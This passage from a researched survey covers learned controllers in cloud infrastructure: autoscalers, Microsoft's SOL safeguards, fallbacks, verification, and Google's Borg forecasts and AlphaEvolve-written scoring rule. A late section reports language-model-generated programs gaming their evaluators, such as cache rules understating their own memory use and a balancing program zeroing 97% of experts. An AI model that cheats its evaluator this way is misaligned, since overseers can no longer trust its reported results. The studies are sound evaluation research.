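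Qiu and colleagues trained AWARE's meta-learner on 800 applications and tested adaptation on another 200. All 1,000 were built from the same 16 pieces, so the test applications were new combinations of familiar parts. This was the easier case for AWARE, which assumes that a new workload resembles those in training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a workload outside that range still needs full training, during which Kubernetes' own rules can run the service.

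AWARE has no check for unfamiliar workloads before the learner acts on them. It detects the problem only when the reward falls, by which time customers may already be waiting. The slides list detecting such workloads as future work. A quick test might compare a new workload's embedding with those from training, since similar programs should have similar embeddings, but the researchers did not try this.

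FIRM used DDPG mainly for quantities that can take any value, such as memory bandwidth, but AWARE also uses it to choose the number of copies, which must be a whole number. Zhang and colleagues blamed this mismatch when DDPG settled on a single copy in their benchmark. Many different outputs round to the same whole number, so the reward stays flat as the output changes, then jumps, and the actor gets little guidance about which way to move. AWARE's results show no such collapse. Training first on the rules' log may have helped, but nobody has tested this.

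The public code, *AWARE*, released by the DEPEND research group at Illinois, includes the application generator and the autoscaler. Its main controller uses PPO, and DDPG appears only among the baselines. This leaves some doubt about which version produced the published numbers, which anyone rerunning the paper's experiments would first need to settle.

There is no public sign that a company has deployed AWARE. Qiu's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, which includes AWARE as a chapter, still describes reliable machine learning for production clouds as an open challenge. Alibaba Cloud has deployed a simpler kind of learning. Its system, described in *AHPA* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), forecasts demand and uses a performance model to plan the number of copies. The forecasts can be checked against actual demand and improved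 without experimenting on customers.

### Letting the learner set only the threshold

Several later autoscalers avoid a handover by leaving the rule in control permanently and using a learner only to adjust its settings. *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (2020), a survey, describes an early example, Horovitz and Arian's Q-Threshold. Q-Threshold keeps two tables of values, one for the upper threshold of processor use and one for the lower, and each action picks a threshold from a short list.

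Letting the learner choose the HPA's target is safer than letting it control the number of copies directly, because the formula limits the effect of its mistakes. Suppose four copies are running at 75% use, and the learner may choose any target from 40% to 80%. The formula then gives between eight copies (4 × 75 ÷ 40 = 7.5, rounded up) and four (4 × 75 ÷ 80 = 3.75, rounded up). At worst, the service runs twice as many copies as necessary or has little spare capacity. A learner that controls the copies directly could remove two of the four and overload the rest. The formula also keeps responding to demand however bad the learner's choice is.

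In a 2023 diploma thesis, Robin Mayerhofer, then a student at the Technical University of Vienna, extended Q-Threshold in response to the usual problems of reinforcement learning, which the thesis lists as long training, poor worst-case performance and policies that people cannot interpret. Letting the learner adjust only the threshold limits the worst case and gives acceptable performance from the start, though Mayerhofer had to make some changes to the original method for it to work.

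The published version, HPAQT, adjusts the HPA's threshold to meet objectives that combine several measurements, rather than simply holding processor use near a fixed level (Mayerhofer, Morichetta and colleagues, 2025). It had a tenth as many violations as Q-Threshold and also beat the standard HPA, with violations below 0.5% over more than 12 hours. Furutanpey and Dustdar, who co-wrote *HPAQT*, later co-wrote the 2026 re-test that criticised weak baselines. The comparison with the HPA needs the same scrutiny, because the ScaleBench tests showed that the HPA's results can change several-fold depending on its target. The test was also too short to include a software update or a weekend.

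Other systems also divide the work between a learner and a simpler controller. *ERDQ-learning* adjusts the HPA's processor threshold in real time, so far in a simulated Kubernetes environment. *Autothrottle* (2022) gives every microservice a simple local controller that changes its processor allocation quickly. A learned controller for the whole application periodically sets the local targets. Each target is the number of times a service uses up its processor quota in a given period, which is easy to measure and follows response times more closely than processor use does. The local controllers can react to a spike without waiting for the learner.

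A learner confined to a rule's settings can still do harm if those settings include hard limits. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) uses a classifier to spot malicious traffic and stop attacks from making the HPA add copies at the operator's expense. When the classifier estimates that more than 1% of requests are attacks, a script cuts the maximum number of copies, and one of the two settings is a single copy. At that setting, the HPA cannot add copies, whatever its formula calculates. If the alarm is false, or if genuine customers arrive during an attack, a service that needs three copies has to manage with one. Such a system needs a minimum number of copies that its learned part cannot override.

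## Microsoft's SOL: safeguards around learners that run on each server

This kind of protection is compulsory in SOL, which Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) designed for agents, the small management programs that a cloud company runs on every server alongside its customers' programs. A developer who writes a learner in SOL must also write checks on its data, accuracy and effects, a default action for when a check fails, and a clean-up step.

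The researchers counted 77 agents on the servers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. These agents do jobs such as installing updates, looking for faults and capping power, and none of them learned on the server itself. The researchers judged that the 27 agents that monitor servers, watch for problems or allocate resources could benefit from doing so. The survey describes production, but the learning agents ran only on one test server.

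### Three agents that learn on the spot

Every second, **SmartOverclock** uses Q-learning to set each virtual machine's processor speed to 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. It cannot measure how fast a customer's program responds, so it treats an increase in instructions completed per second as a sign that a higher speed helps. It picks a speed at random 10% of the time.

**SmartHarvest**, which comes from earlier research, predicts how many processor cores customers will need over the next 25 milliseconds and lends the rest to a special virtual machine.

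**SmartMemory** decides which regions of memory can move to a cheaper, slower tier. It has to scan regions to find out which are busy, but scanning slows the customer's program, so SmartMemory learns how rarely it can scan each region without missing much activity.

A central service could not do this work, because its forecasts would arrive after the 25 milliseconds had passed and the data are too large to send. A virtual machine with 16 GB of memory has about four million pages, and recording one bit for each page every 300 milliseconds produces 100 MB a minute. But with learning on the server, engineers can't test the finished model before it affects customers, because it learns from those customers' workloads. AWARE and IBM's hybrid RL could train on a log first, whereas SOL has to catch bad models while they are running.

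### The failures and the checks

SOL is designed to handle bad input data, an inaccurate model, late predictions, and interference from outside the agent, such as a virtual machine moving to another server. The table gives each agent's check and what happens when that check fails.

| Failure | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input data | Discard readings outside the possible range | Discard these too, and any taken while customers are using all their cores | Discard scans that return an error |
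| Inaccurate model | If higher speeds have earned too little over 10 seconds, use normal speed | If customers run out of idle cores too often, lend fewer | If scans miss over 25% of accesses, offer only the coldest 5% of regions for slow memory |
| Late prediction | After 5 seconds, use normal speed | After 100 milliseconds, return all cores | Leave memory where it is |
| Interference, or harm from any other cause | If the processor has done little useful work over 100 seconds, use normal speed | If customers' programs wait too long for a core, return all cores | If over 20% of accesses go to slow memory, bring back the 100 busiest regions |
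| Clean-up step | Stop the agent and restore normal speed | Stop the agent and return all cores | Stop the agent and bring regions back until fast memory is full |

SmartHarvest discards readings from periods when every core is busy because they don't show the true demand. A customer using all eight of its cores may have needed eight or twelve, and a model that learns "eight" will predict too low from then on.

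The accuracy checks differ in quality. SmartMemory scans a random 10% of regions at the highest rate and compares its model with the measured result. SmartOverclock compares the reward it received at a higher speed with an estimate of the reward it would have received at normal speed.

The check for harm monitors the effect on customers or on the server, not the model. It can therefore catch unforeseen failures, but only once they have begun to do damage.

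### Why learning and acting run in separate loops

In SOL, one loop collects data, updates the model, and puts each prediction in a queue with an expiry time attached to the prediction. A second loop takes predictions from the queue and acts on them. If no fresh prediction arrives within a time limit, the second loop takes the safe option.

SOL runs learning and acting in separate loops because agents run at low priority and under tight limits, such as 1% of processor time. When customers are busy, an agent may have to wait, and this delays learning most because it needs far more computation than acting. Suppose SmartHarvest has lent out six cores when a customer's demand jumps, leaving the learner short of processor time. A single loop would keep the cores on loan until the learner caught up, whereas the separate acting loop returns them after 100 milliseconds.

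Separate loops also let an inaccurate model recover. When a model fails its accuracy check, SOL blocks its predictions but keeps training it, then uses its predictions again once it passes. In the cooling trials, by contrast, a person had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

If the agent crashes or hangs, site engineers can run the clean-up step without knowing how the agent works. The step is safe to run at any time and more than once.

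### What happened when the researchers broke things

Wang and colleagues injected failures into each agent and measured the damage with and without the relevant safeguard.

| Agent and failure | Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock, 5% of readings out of range | Performance lost | 17% | None |
| SmartOverclock, model always picks top speed for a program that is waiting on the disk | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
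| SmartOverclock, learning stalls for 30 seconds as a batch of work ends | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
| SmartHarvest, learns from fully busy periods | Rise in the customer's slowest response times | Up to 40% | Well under 10% |
| SmartHarvest, learning stalls for 1 second as demand rises | Rise in the customer's slowest response times | Up to 30% | Up to 3 times smaller |
| SmartMemory, program alternates between 150 seconds of work and 80 of sleep | Time within its SLO | 66% | 90% |

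The SmartMemory test shows why an agent needs to check both for harm and for model accuracy. With only the check for harm, the agent recovered quickly from brief violations but took minutes to get back within the SLO when the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds. With the accuracy check as well, the agent stopped using the model and avoided the longer violation.

When nothing failed, SmartOverclock was a reasonable compromise between speed and power use. On a program that alternates between bursts of work and idleness, a fixed 2.3 GHz was 13% faster than SmartOverclock but used twice the power. The safeguards also added little code. SmartHarvest took about 1,900 lines in its original form and 1,990 in SOL with the full set of checks.

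The tests used failures that the checks were well suited to catch, though. The bad readings were out of range, so a range check could detect them, but it would miss a counter stuck at a plausible value. The stalls affected only the learning loop. If a busy server starved the whole agent, the acting loop would stop too, and customers would depend on somebody running the clean-up step. The researchers also ran each agent on its own, so the tests don't show what happens when one agent speeds up a processor whose cores another is lending out.

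### Returning to a simple policy

SOL's checks are specific to each agent. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, had tried a single check on the state of the whole system. Their learner spreads requests over ten simulated servers of different speeds. For each request it chooses a server and a time limit, after which it sends a duplicate to another server in case the first is stuck. Duplicates help when load is light but can overwhelm the servers when it is heavy.

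If any server's queue reaches 100 requests, a fallback controller takes over. It sends each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until every queue is empty. While the fallback is in control, the learner receives the same penalty as for 500 unfinished requests. Without this penalty, the learner would learn to trigger the fallback as fast as possible, because the fallback does better than the learner's early, nearly random policy. If the fallback is triggered repeatedly after a long stable period, the learner also explores more, on the assumption that the workload has changed.

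The researchers changed the workload three times without warning, by altering the mix of request sizes, doubling the request rate and shuffling the servers' speeds. After each change, a queue soon passed 100, the fallback drained it, and the learner adapted. No queue reached 300, and response times stayed under 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, the learner's queues grew without limit within the first 1% of the run. On two of the workloads, the adapted policy cut response times by 9.8% and 11.5% compared with the best fixed rule.

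After each change, the learner drove a queue past the limit and the fallback had to correct this, so Mao and colleagues' claim that the learner never does worse than its fallback is too strong. People also have to set the limit by hand, and the fallback drains the queues only if the servers can handle the total load. The training method can't learn from the fallback's decisions, so that data is wasted.

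The method also assumes that a safe fallback exists. The simple threshold autoscaler in the 2026 re-test collapsed when its readings arrived late, so it would have been a poor fallback for that fault. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports the same problem with simulated robots, where some weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as the learner had alone. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to switch between a learner and a fallback that provably keeps the fallback's guarantee of reaching its goal. To use it in a data centre, somebody would first have to prove that the fallback has such a guarantee.

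### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A long queue shows that something has already gone wrong. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for earlier signs that a learner is outside the conditions it trained on. They compared three:

- **Unfamiliar readings.** A program learns the region that contains most of the training data. If recent readings fall outside it three times in a row, the fallback takes over.
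- **Disagreement over actions.** Five copies of the learner train from different random starts, and the fallback takes over when their choices diverge.
- **Disagreement over values.** Five networks estimate the value function of a single policy, and the fallback takes over when their estimates diverge.

The tests used video streaming rather than servers. The learner, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of video, and the fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the viewer's device has already stored. The tests covered six sets of network conditions, two recorded from mobile phone networks and four artificial, which gave 30 ways to train on one set and test on another.

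Pensieve beat the simple rule when training and test conditions matched, but usually lost to it when they didn't, and sometimes did worse than choosing at random. All three detectors improved its average and worst results in the mismatched cases. The detector for unfamiliar readings had the best average and the best worst case, while the one for disagreement over values had the highest peaks. The one for disagreement over actions did by far the worst, with an average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that several different policies can be equally good, so the five copies disagree even in familiar conditions, and a threshold high enough to allow for this will miss real trouble. Google's cooling controller also measures disagreement, but over predicted temperatures and power use, which avoids that problem.

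A detector with a sensitive threshold switches to the fallback even when the learner is doing well, and the safeguards reduced Pensieve's performance somewhat in familiar conditions. Speed may also limit where the method works. The disagreement checks took 3 to 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for video but would take up 12–16% of SmartHarvest's 25-millisecond cycle. The check for unfamiliar readings took half a millisecond and trained in under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network. It would be a natural first check to try in a system like AWARE.

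### Proving what a learned policy will do

The safeguards described so far act while the controller is running. Formal verification tries to establish beforehand whether a trained network can ever break a given rule. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and searches the range for an input that produces that output. If there is none, the rule holds for every input in the range, including those never tested. Otherwise, the tool returns the input it found as a counterexample.

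A controller's action affects its next input, so some rules concern a series of decisions. To check *k* decisions in a row, whiRL joins *k* copies of the network and requires each copy's input to be a possible result of the previous copy's output. In the worst case, the checking time grows like 2^*n* for a network of *n* neurons and like 2^(*kn*) for *k* copies. For a 48-neuron network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, checking one rule took seconds for three decisions, hours for seven or eight, and more than a day for nine.

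Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then proved the rule that the sender must eventually slow down if the network keeps losing data. The proof covers runs of any length and took about four and a half hours. They showed that five consecutive violations are impossible from any starting point, reachable or not. An endless run of violations would include five in a row, so it is also impossible.

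Both groups also checked DeepRM, the scheduler that takes an image of the cluster as input. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it to always choose its highest-rated action and tested it against four rules.

| Situation | Required action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity free, five small jobs waiting | Start a job | Proved |
| Cluster empty, one job waiting that needs all of it | Start the job | Counterexample |
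| Cluster full, five small jobs waiting | Wait | Counterexample |
| Cluster full, five large jobs waiting | Wait | Counterexample |

Amir and colleagues found that the counterexamples for a full cluster were systematic. When the five waiting jobs are identical, the network always prefers starting the second job to waiting, no matter how full the cluster is.

This matters less than it seems. In DeepRM's simulator, choosing a job that doesn't fit has the same effect as waiting, so training did not reward the network for distinguishing the two. Choosing such jobs could still cause problems on a real cluster that handles impossible requests differently. Refusing to start one huge job on an empty cluster may be good scheduling, since DeepRM's gains came largely from holding back long jobs. The proofs are sound, but people wrote the rules, and a sensible-sounding rule can forbid behaviour that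 makes a controller useful.

The tools also handle only fairly small neural networks, and whiRL handles only policies without randomness. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) point out in *C3* that a verifier's yes-or-no answer doesn't show a learner how to improve. Later work feeds the verifier's results into training. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS post by a team that wants to rebuild the operating system around learned policies, lists two such systems from 2026: Canopy, for sending data over networks, and Galileo, for controlling microservices.

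### Guardrails for learned policies

Verification needs a model of the system around the learner, and such models are hard to write for an operating system. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), who belong to the same project, therefore still want monitoring at run time. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, they propose "guardrails", which each pair a property with an action to take when the system violates it. A developer would write only the pair, and software would turn it into a monitor inside the operating system.

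The properties cover inputs, outputs and results. Inputs should resemble the training data, and outputs should be legal and stay steady when the inputs barely change. For results, a learned policy for choosing what to drop from a cache, for example, should do better than dropping items at random, and any policy's benefits should outweigh the overhead of running it. The possible actions are to log the problem, switch to a trusted policy, retrain, or slow down or stop other programs to free resources.

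Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying every check to a single agent. Fair sharing of processor time might depend on several learned policies, and each could pass its own checks while together they starved a program. They also object that SOL leaves developers to write the checks, which takes considerable effort. Guardrails would remove some of that work, but someone would still have to decide what counts as fair or fast enough. For this, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs.

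The researchers acknowledge that a hostile program could exploit the proposal by repeatedly triggering retraining. Stopping another program to compensate for a learner's failure also puts the burden on a customer who did nothing wrong, and they would reserve it for cases where no trusted policy can take over. The design is still at an early stage, and the SIGOPS post describes monitors of this kind as a direction for research.

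## Google's Borg: learned forecasts and a rule written by a model

SOL's learning agents ran on a single test server. Google has used learning on a far larger scale in Borg, which assigns programs to the company's machines. Borg still places programs by rules, but learned models predict some of the numbers those rules use, such as how much memory a program needs or how long a virtual machine will run. Language models also wrote one of the rules.

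### How Borg fills machines

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, which manages machines in groups of typically about 10,000. Each group has a central controller, which runs in five copies in case one fails. Users submit jobs, each made up of one or more tasks that run the same program. Like the Kubernetes scheduler, Borg's scheduler rules out the machines that cannot run a task, scores the rest and picks the best.

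Google's first scoring method spread tasks over all the machines. This left room for sudden spikes in load, but few machines had enough space for a large task. Filling each machine as tightly as possible keeps others empty but leaves no room for a task whose owner underestimated its needs. By 2015 Borg used a compromise that tried to reduce stranded resources, meaning capacity that no task can use because the machine has run out of something else. This method packed machines 3–5% more efficiently than the tightest-fit method.

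Suppose machine A has 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory free, and machine B has 8 cores and 64 GB. Task X needs 4 cores and 32 GB. Task Y, which arrives next, needs 16 cores and 32 GB. If Borg puts X on A, X uses all of A's free memory and the remaining 12 cores are stranded. Y then fits nowhere, because B has only 8 cores. If Borg puts X on B instead, Y fits on A exactly, and B still has 4 cores and 32 GB free.

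### Autopilot: limits based on past use

Good packing also depends on setting accurate limits on the processor time and memory that each job's tasks may use. Borg may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, either at once (a hard limit) or only when the machine runs short of memory (a soft limit). People therefore request more than their tasks need, and the unused part, called slack, is unavailable to other important jobs.

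*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the autoscaler that Google built to set these limits. Jobs it controlled already accounted for over 48% of Google's resource use. The autoscaler can also change the number of tasks, as the HPA does, but the paper concentrates on memory limits.

Autopilot's simpler method uses a moving window. It summarises each job's use every five minutes and halves the weight of each reading every 48 hours for memory and every 12 hours for processor time. For most large jobs, the memory limit starts from the 98th percentile of these weighted readings. For small jobs, it starts from the recent peak, because losing one of a few tasks does more harm. Autopilot then adds a margin of 10–15% and applies the highest result from the past hour, so that limits rise quickly and fall slowly.

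A percentile that counts only time can be misleading. If a service uses one core for nine minutes and ten cores for one minute, its 90th percentile by time is one core, yet more than half of its work is done in the ten-core minute. For services that users are waiting on, Autopilot weights each processor reading by the amount of work it represents, which raises the 90th percentile in this example to ten cores. The Kubernetes Vertical Pod Autoscaler, one of the rule-based controllers AWARE learned from, is based on Autopilot's moving windows.

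The second method learns which settings suit each job. It runs many simple models side by side, each with its own safety margin and its own rate of discounting old readings. Each model scores every possible limit:

cost = *a* × (readings above the limit) + *b* × (readings below the limit) + a penalty if the limit changes

Suppose a job's ten latest readings are eight of 4 GB, one of 6 GB and one of 9 GB, and its current limit is 4 GB. The table uses invented weights of *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, with a penalty of 2, and leaves out older readings.

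| Possible limit | Readings above | Readings below | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 GB | 1 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| 9 GB | 0 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

This model keeps the limit at 4 GB and adds its margin. With *a* = 10, the costs would be 20, 20 and 11, and it would move to 9 GB. Autopilot then uses the model that would have had the lowest cost on the job's recent history, with a further penalty for switching models. Engineers choose the weights by simulating Autopilot on recorded use and examining the jobs it handles worst.

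The method resembles a bandit problem, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The program normally sees only the result of the option it chose, so it has to try the others to learn about them. Once Autopilot knows how much memory a job used, it can calculate how well every limit would have performed, because memory use seldom depends on the limit unless Borg kills a task. It can therefore learn without trying bad limits on live services, whereas IBM's 2005 learner had to make random allocations.

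### Less waste and fewer memory failures

The researchers sampled 5,000 long-running jobs of each kind over one month. A day counts as serious in the table if memory failures killed five of a job's tasks or a seventh of them, whichever was more.

| How the job's limit was set | Average slack | Days with no memory failure | Serious days |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
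| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | Over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, learned choice | 23% | Over 99.5% | 98 |

The learned method halved slack compared with soft limits set by hand and had about a tenth as many serious days. It caused more memory failures in total than the moving window (0.013 per task per day against 0.002), but spread them across jobs that could tolerate losing a task. The researchers designed it to make this trade-off.

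Job owners mostly decided whether to use Autopilot, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, owners of jobs with erratic memory use may have kept manual limits. The researchers therefore also followed 500 jobs as they switched to Autopilot. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before the switch to 20% in the month after, and job-days with a memory failure fell from 348 to 48. However, almost all of these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits, which by themselves make Borg less likely to kill a task. The sample also left out jobs that had failed to migrate. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed records from eight Google clusters in *Borg* and also found automatic adjustment of limits effective.

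Google introduced new versions of Autopilot in stages. Each version ran first on recorded data and then in shadow mode beside the live version. Next it set limits for a few users in one cluster, where even a complete failure would do limited harm because traffic could move to other clusters. It then spread cluster by cluster, with several hours between steps. Owners of jobs that did not use Autopilot could see the limits it would have set.

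### Forecasting how long a virtual machine will run

Borg also places the virtual machines that Google's cloud customers rent. Keeping some physical machines completely empty leaves space for large virtual machines, lets engineers update a machine without disturbing anyone, and allows Google to switch it to a low-power mode. One long-running virtual machine can keep a physical machine occupied for weeks. The scheduler can avoid this by grouping virtual machines that will finish at about the same time, if it can forecast those times.

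In *LAVA*, Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) found that 88% of virtual machines ran for less than an hour, but that those running longer used 98% of the resources. Earlier methods forecast each virtual machine's lifetime only once, when it started. If each forecast of a short life has a 1% chance of being wrong, a physical machine that receives 70 virtual machines with such forecasts has a 50% chance of holding at least one long-lived one. Microsoft researchers had found that their best method of this kind quickly lost its advantage as forecasts became less accurate, and they deployed one that tolerated errors better but had smaller gains.

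Google repeats the forecast as the virtual machine runs. Suppose that of 100 virtual machines with the same description, 90 run for an hour and ten run for ten days. The average is just over one day, which is wrong for all of them. But a machine still running after two hours must be one of the ten, so the forecast can change to about ten more days. In one of Google's own examples, the expected remaining lifetime was 0.2 days at the start, four days once the machine had run for a day, and ten days once it had run for a week.

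The forecasts come from 2,000 small decision trees, trained on about a million examples with inputs such as the virtual machine's size, location and running time so far. With a cutoff of seven days, the trees find 70% of the long-lived virtual machines, and 99% of the machines they label long-lived do last more than seven days.

### One more line in the scoring order

Borg compares physical machines on one criterion at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie. Google put the criterion that uses the forecast near the bottom of this order, just above the packing score. This criterion measures how much longer the physical machine would stay occupied if it took the new virtual machine, rounded into steps. The table is for a virtual machine that is expected to run for another five hours.

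| Physical machine | Expected to become empty in | Added delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | None | 0 |
| B | 3 hours 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 2 |
| C | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes | 5 |

Borg would choose A. If several physical machines had a penalty of 0, the packing score would decide between them. A wrong forecast can waste space, but it cannot override higher-priority criteria, such as spreading copies of a service so that one fault does not stop them all.

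To measure the gain, Google split the machines in each of three pools in half and used forecasts in one half. The share of empty machines rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. In two other pools, Google used forecasts on all the machines and compared the results with a statistical projection. The estimated rises were 4.9 and 6.1 points, with wide margins of error (0.5 to 9.2 and 1.9 to 10.0). In the first of these two pools, stranded processor capacity also fell by 3% and stranded memory by 2%. Google then used forecasts in all pools for one type of virtual machine, which raised the share of empty machines by 4 points. Each point is worth about 1% of a cluster's capacity if Google puts the empty machines to use.

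These figures are for the cautious version, which adds one line to the scoring order. A bolder version fills gaps with virtual machines expected to run for a tenth as long or less. In simulation it did slightly better, at 6.5 points against 6.1, while a single forecast at the start gave 5.0.

### Why the forecasts run inside the scheduler

Companies often run learned models on separate servers that other programs query over the network. At Google, those servers would themselves run on Borg. Worah and Maas (2025) explain in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* that a failure of the model servers could then spread to the scheduler, which would be needed to restart them. Google's engineers therefore compiled the model into the scheduler program rather than loading it from a shared file system.

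Compiling the model into Borg also meant that every new version went through the same tests and gradual release as any other change to Borg. A forecast takes about 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than in Microsoft's system, so repeating it takes little time. The engineers found that the model stays accurate for weeks but needs retraining about once a month, as new kinds of work arrive and old ones change.

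The project began in 2020 and quickly produced working versions in simulation, but the forecasts went into production only in early 2024. Most of that time went into making them fit for a live system. Google required an interpretable model, which favoured decision trees. Engineers added monitoring to track how often the forecast decided a placement, and in an early deployment they found a bug that made Borg call the model incorrectly.

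### A scoring rule written by language models

Meanwhile another Google team was improving the packing rule itself. It used AlphaEvolve, a system built to improve computer programs by trial and selection (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A database holds earlier versions of a program with their scores. AlphaEvolve shows some of these to Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes to the code. An evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the promising ones go into the database. People supply the starting program and the evaluator.

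For Borg, the starting program was the scoring function already in use. The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that replayed past snapshots of their work and capacity. The search arrived at a formula that uses only the task's needs and the machine's free capacity. If *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the task would take, and *m* the share of its free memory, then

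score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest, at 2, when the task would take equal shares of both resources, and it grows as the shares diverge. The rule therefore favours machines whose free capacity has the same proportions as the task's needs. The table applies the rule to task X from the earlier example, which needs 4 cores and 32 GB, and adds a third machine.

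| Machine | Free capacity | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 1 | −5.5 |
| B | 8 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| C | 32 cores, 256 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

The rule ranks B above A, which avoids stranding A's 12 cores. But it ranks C above B, because the formula also penalises taking a large share of a machine's free resources. The rule therefore leans towards emptier machines, as Borg's first scoring method did, so Borg's other criteria must be what keeps some machines empty. An engineer can work this out from the formula before the rule runs, and can also see that a task requesting no processor time would cause a division by zero, which some other part of Borg has to prevent.

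### Testing, release and the 0.7%

Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads and capacity that the search had not used. It did better than the existing rule, so Google deployed it on all its machines. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in production for more than a year.

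Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. Google has not described how it took these measurements, although it published the split-pool comparisons and margins of error for the lifetime forecasts. The method matters because the gain is small and the mix of work on the machines changes all the time.

Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which DeepRM and Decima use, partly because AlphaEvolve's code performed better. They also wanted a rule that engineers could easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy, because so much depends on Borg. They give no figures for the reinforcement-learning alternative, so outsiders cannot judge how much better the code performed. The practical reasons are easier to accept, and they fit Khilji and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning has hardly reached production in this field.

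Like Huawei's learned scoring weights, the rule ranks only machines that can run the task, so a bad score can put the task on a poorly suited machine but not on one that can't run it.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. The system had found better rules for what to keep in a cache in two days, instead of months. It had also changed how the Spanner database reorganises stored data, which cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. The report gives no newer figure for Borg.

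### What readable code leaves open

Reading a rule shows what it does, but not whether the score used to select it measured the right thing. An evolutionary search tries many programs and keeps those with the highest scores. If the simulator contains an error that raises scores, the search is likely to find programs that benefit from it.

*Vulcan* (2025) describes a language model that wrote 50 rules for managing a cache. Each rule had to include a figure for the memory its own records used. All 50 figures were too low, so the rules exceeded their memory budget, but the evaluator still credited the search with a 3–5.1% improvement over discarding the oldest item first. It also passed rules with memory-safety bugs, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. The researchers found the false figures by reading the code, so the rules' readability helped only because someone checked them.

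*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) gives another example, in which generated programs had to balance work between the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large AI model. One program achieved an even balance by giving no weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers found that such cheating was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. They recommend restricting the edits so that there is less cheating for the evaluator to detect.

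Borg's rule was much less exposed to this. The formula takes four inputs and returns a single number, so it cannot report its own memory use incorrectly or place a task where it does not fit. The remaining risk is that the simulator left something out. If tightly packed tasks slow one another down on real machines and the simulator does not model this, the unseen test data would not reveal the problem, because the same simulator scored that data. Only measurements on live machines could show it, and the published ones cover recovered capacity, not response times.

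Workload shift also affects readable rules. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a language model write cache rules for particular records of past requests, and tested 500 candidates for each record. All eight winners matched or beat 14 established rules on the record used to select them. Results varied widely on other records from the same source. One rule beat all the established ones on 48% of a set of 105 records, and another on only 14%. Although the better of the two beat them all on fewer than half of the records, it still had the second-highest average on the set.

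That rule is also harder to interpret than Borg's. It adds 20 points for each past request, subtracts one point for every 300 units of time since the last request, and includes several similar constants. An engineer can follow every line without knowing why the constant is 300 or how the rule will behave when traffic changes.

More careful evaluation may also shrink the gains. *AgentServeSim* (2026) used a simulator that its designers had checked against a real system for running AI agents, and let generated rules use only information available in live operation. After 50 rounds, the best scheduling rule had an average completion time of 2,546 seconds, 2.8% less than the 2,619 seconds of the hand-written rule the search started from. A search on another part of the system gained 0.5%.

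Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPOIESIS*, describe a system that adapts to workload shift by continually rewriting its scheduling code while it answers requests to a language model. It tests each new version on recent traffic in a simulator and installs any that score better. They report an average improvement of 34% over existing systems. In their tests, a fixed rule tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput during bursts.

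But automatic installation removes much of the benefit of readable code, because a new rule can take effect before anyone has read it. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) describes a method that generates readable scheduling and routing programs by learning from trained neural policies. It warns that such code may contain defects, fail when conditions change or omit goals such as fairness, and it calls for code review and realistic operational testing before deployment. Borg's scoring rule is short enough for an engineer to review in minutes, and it has stayed the same long enough for Google to measure its effect.

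## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: automation that failed without learning

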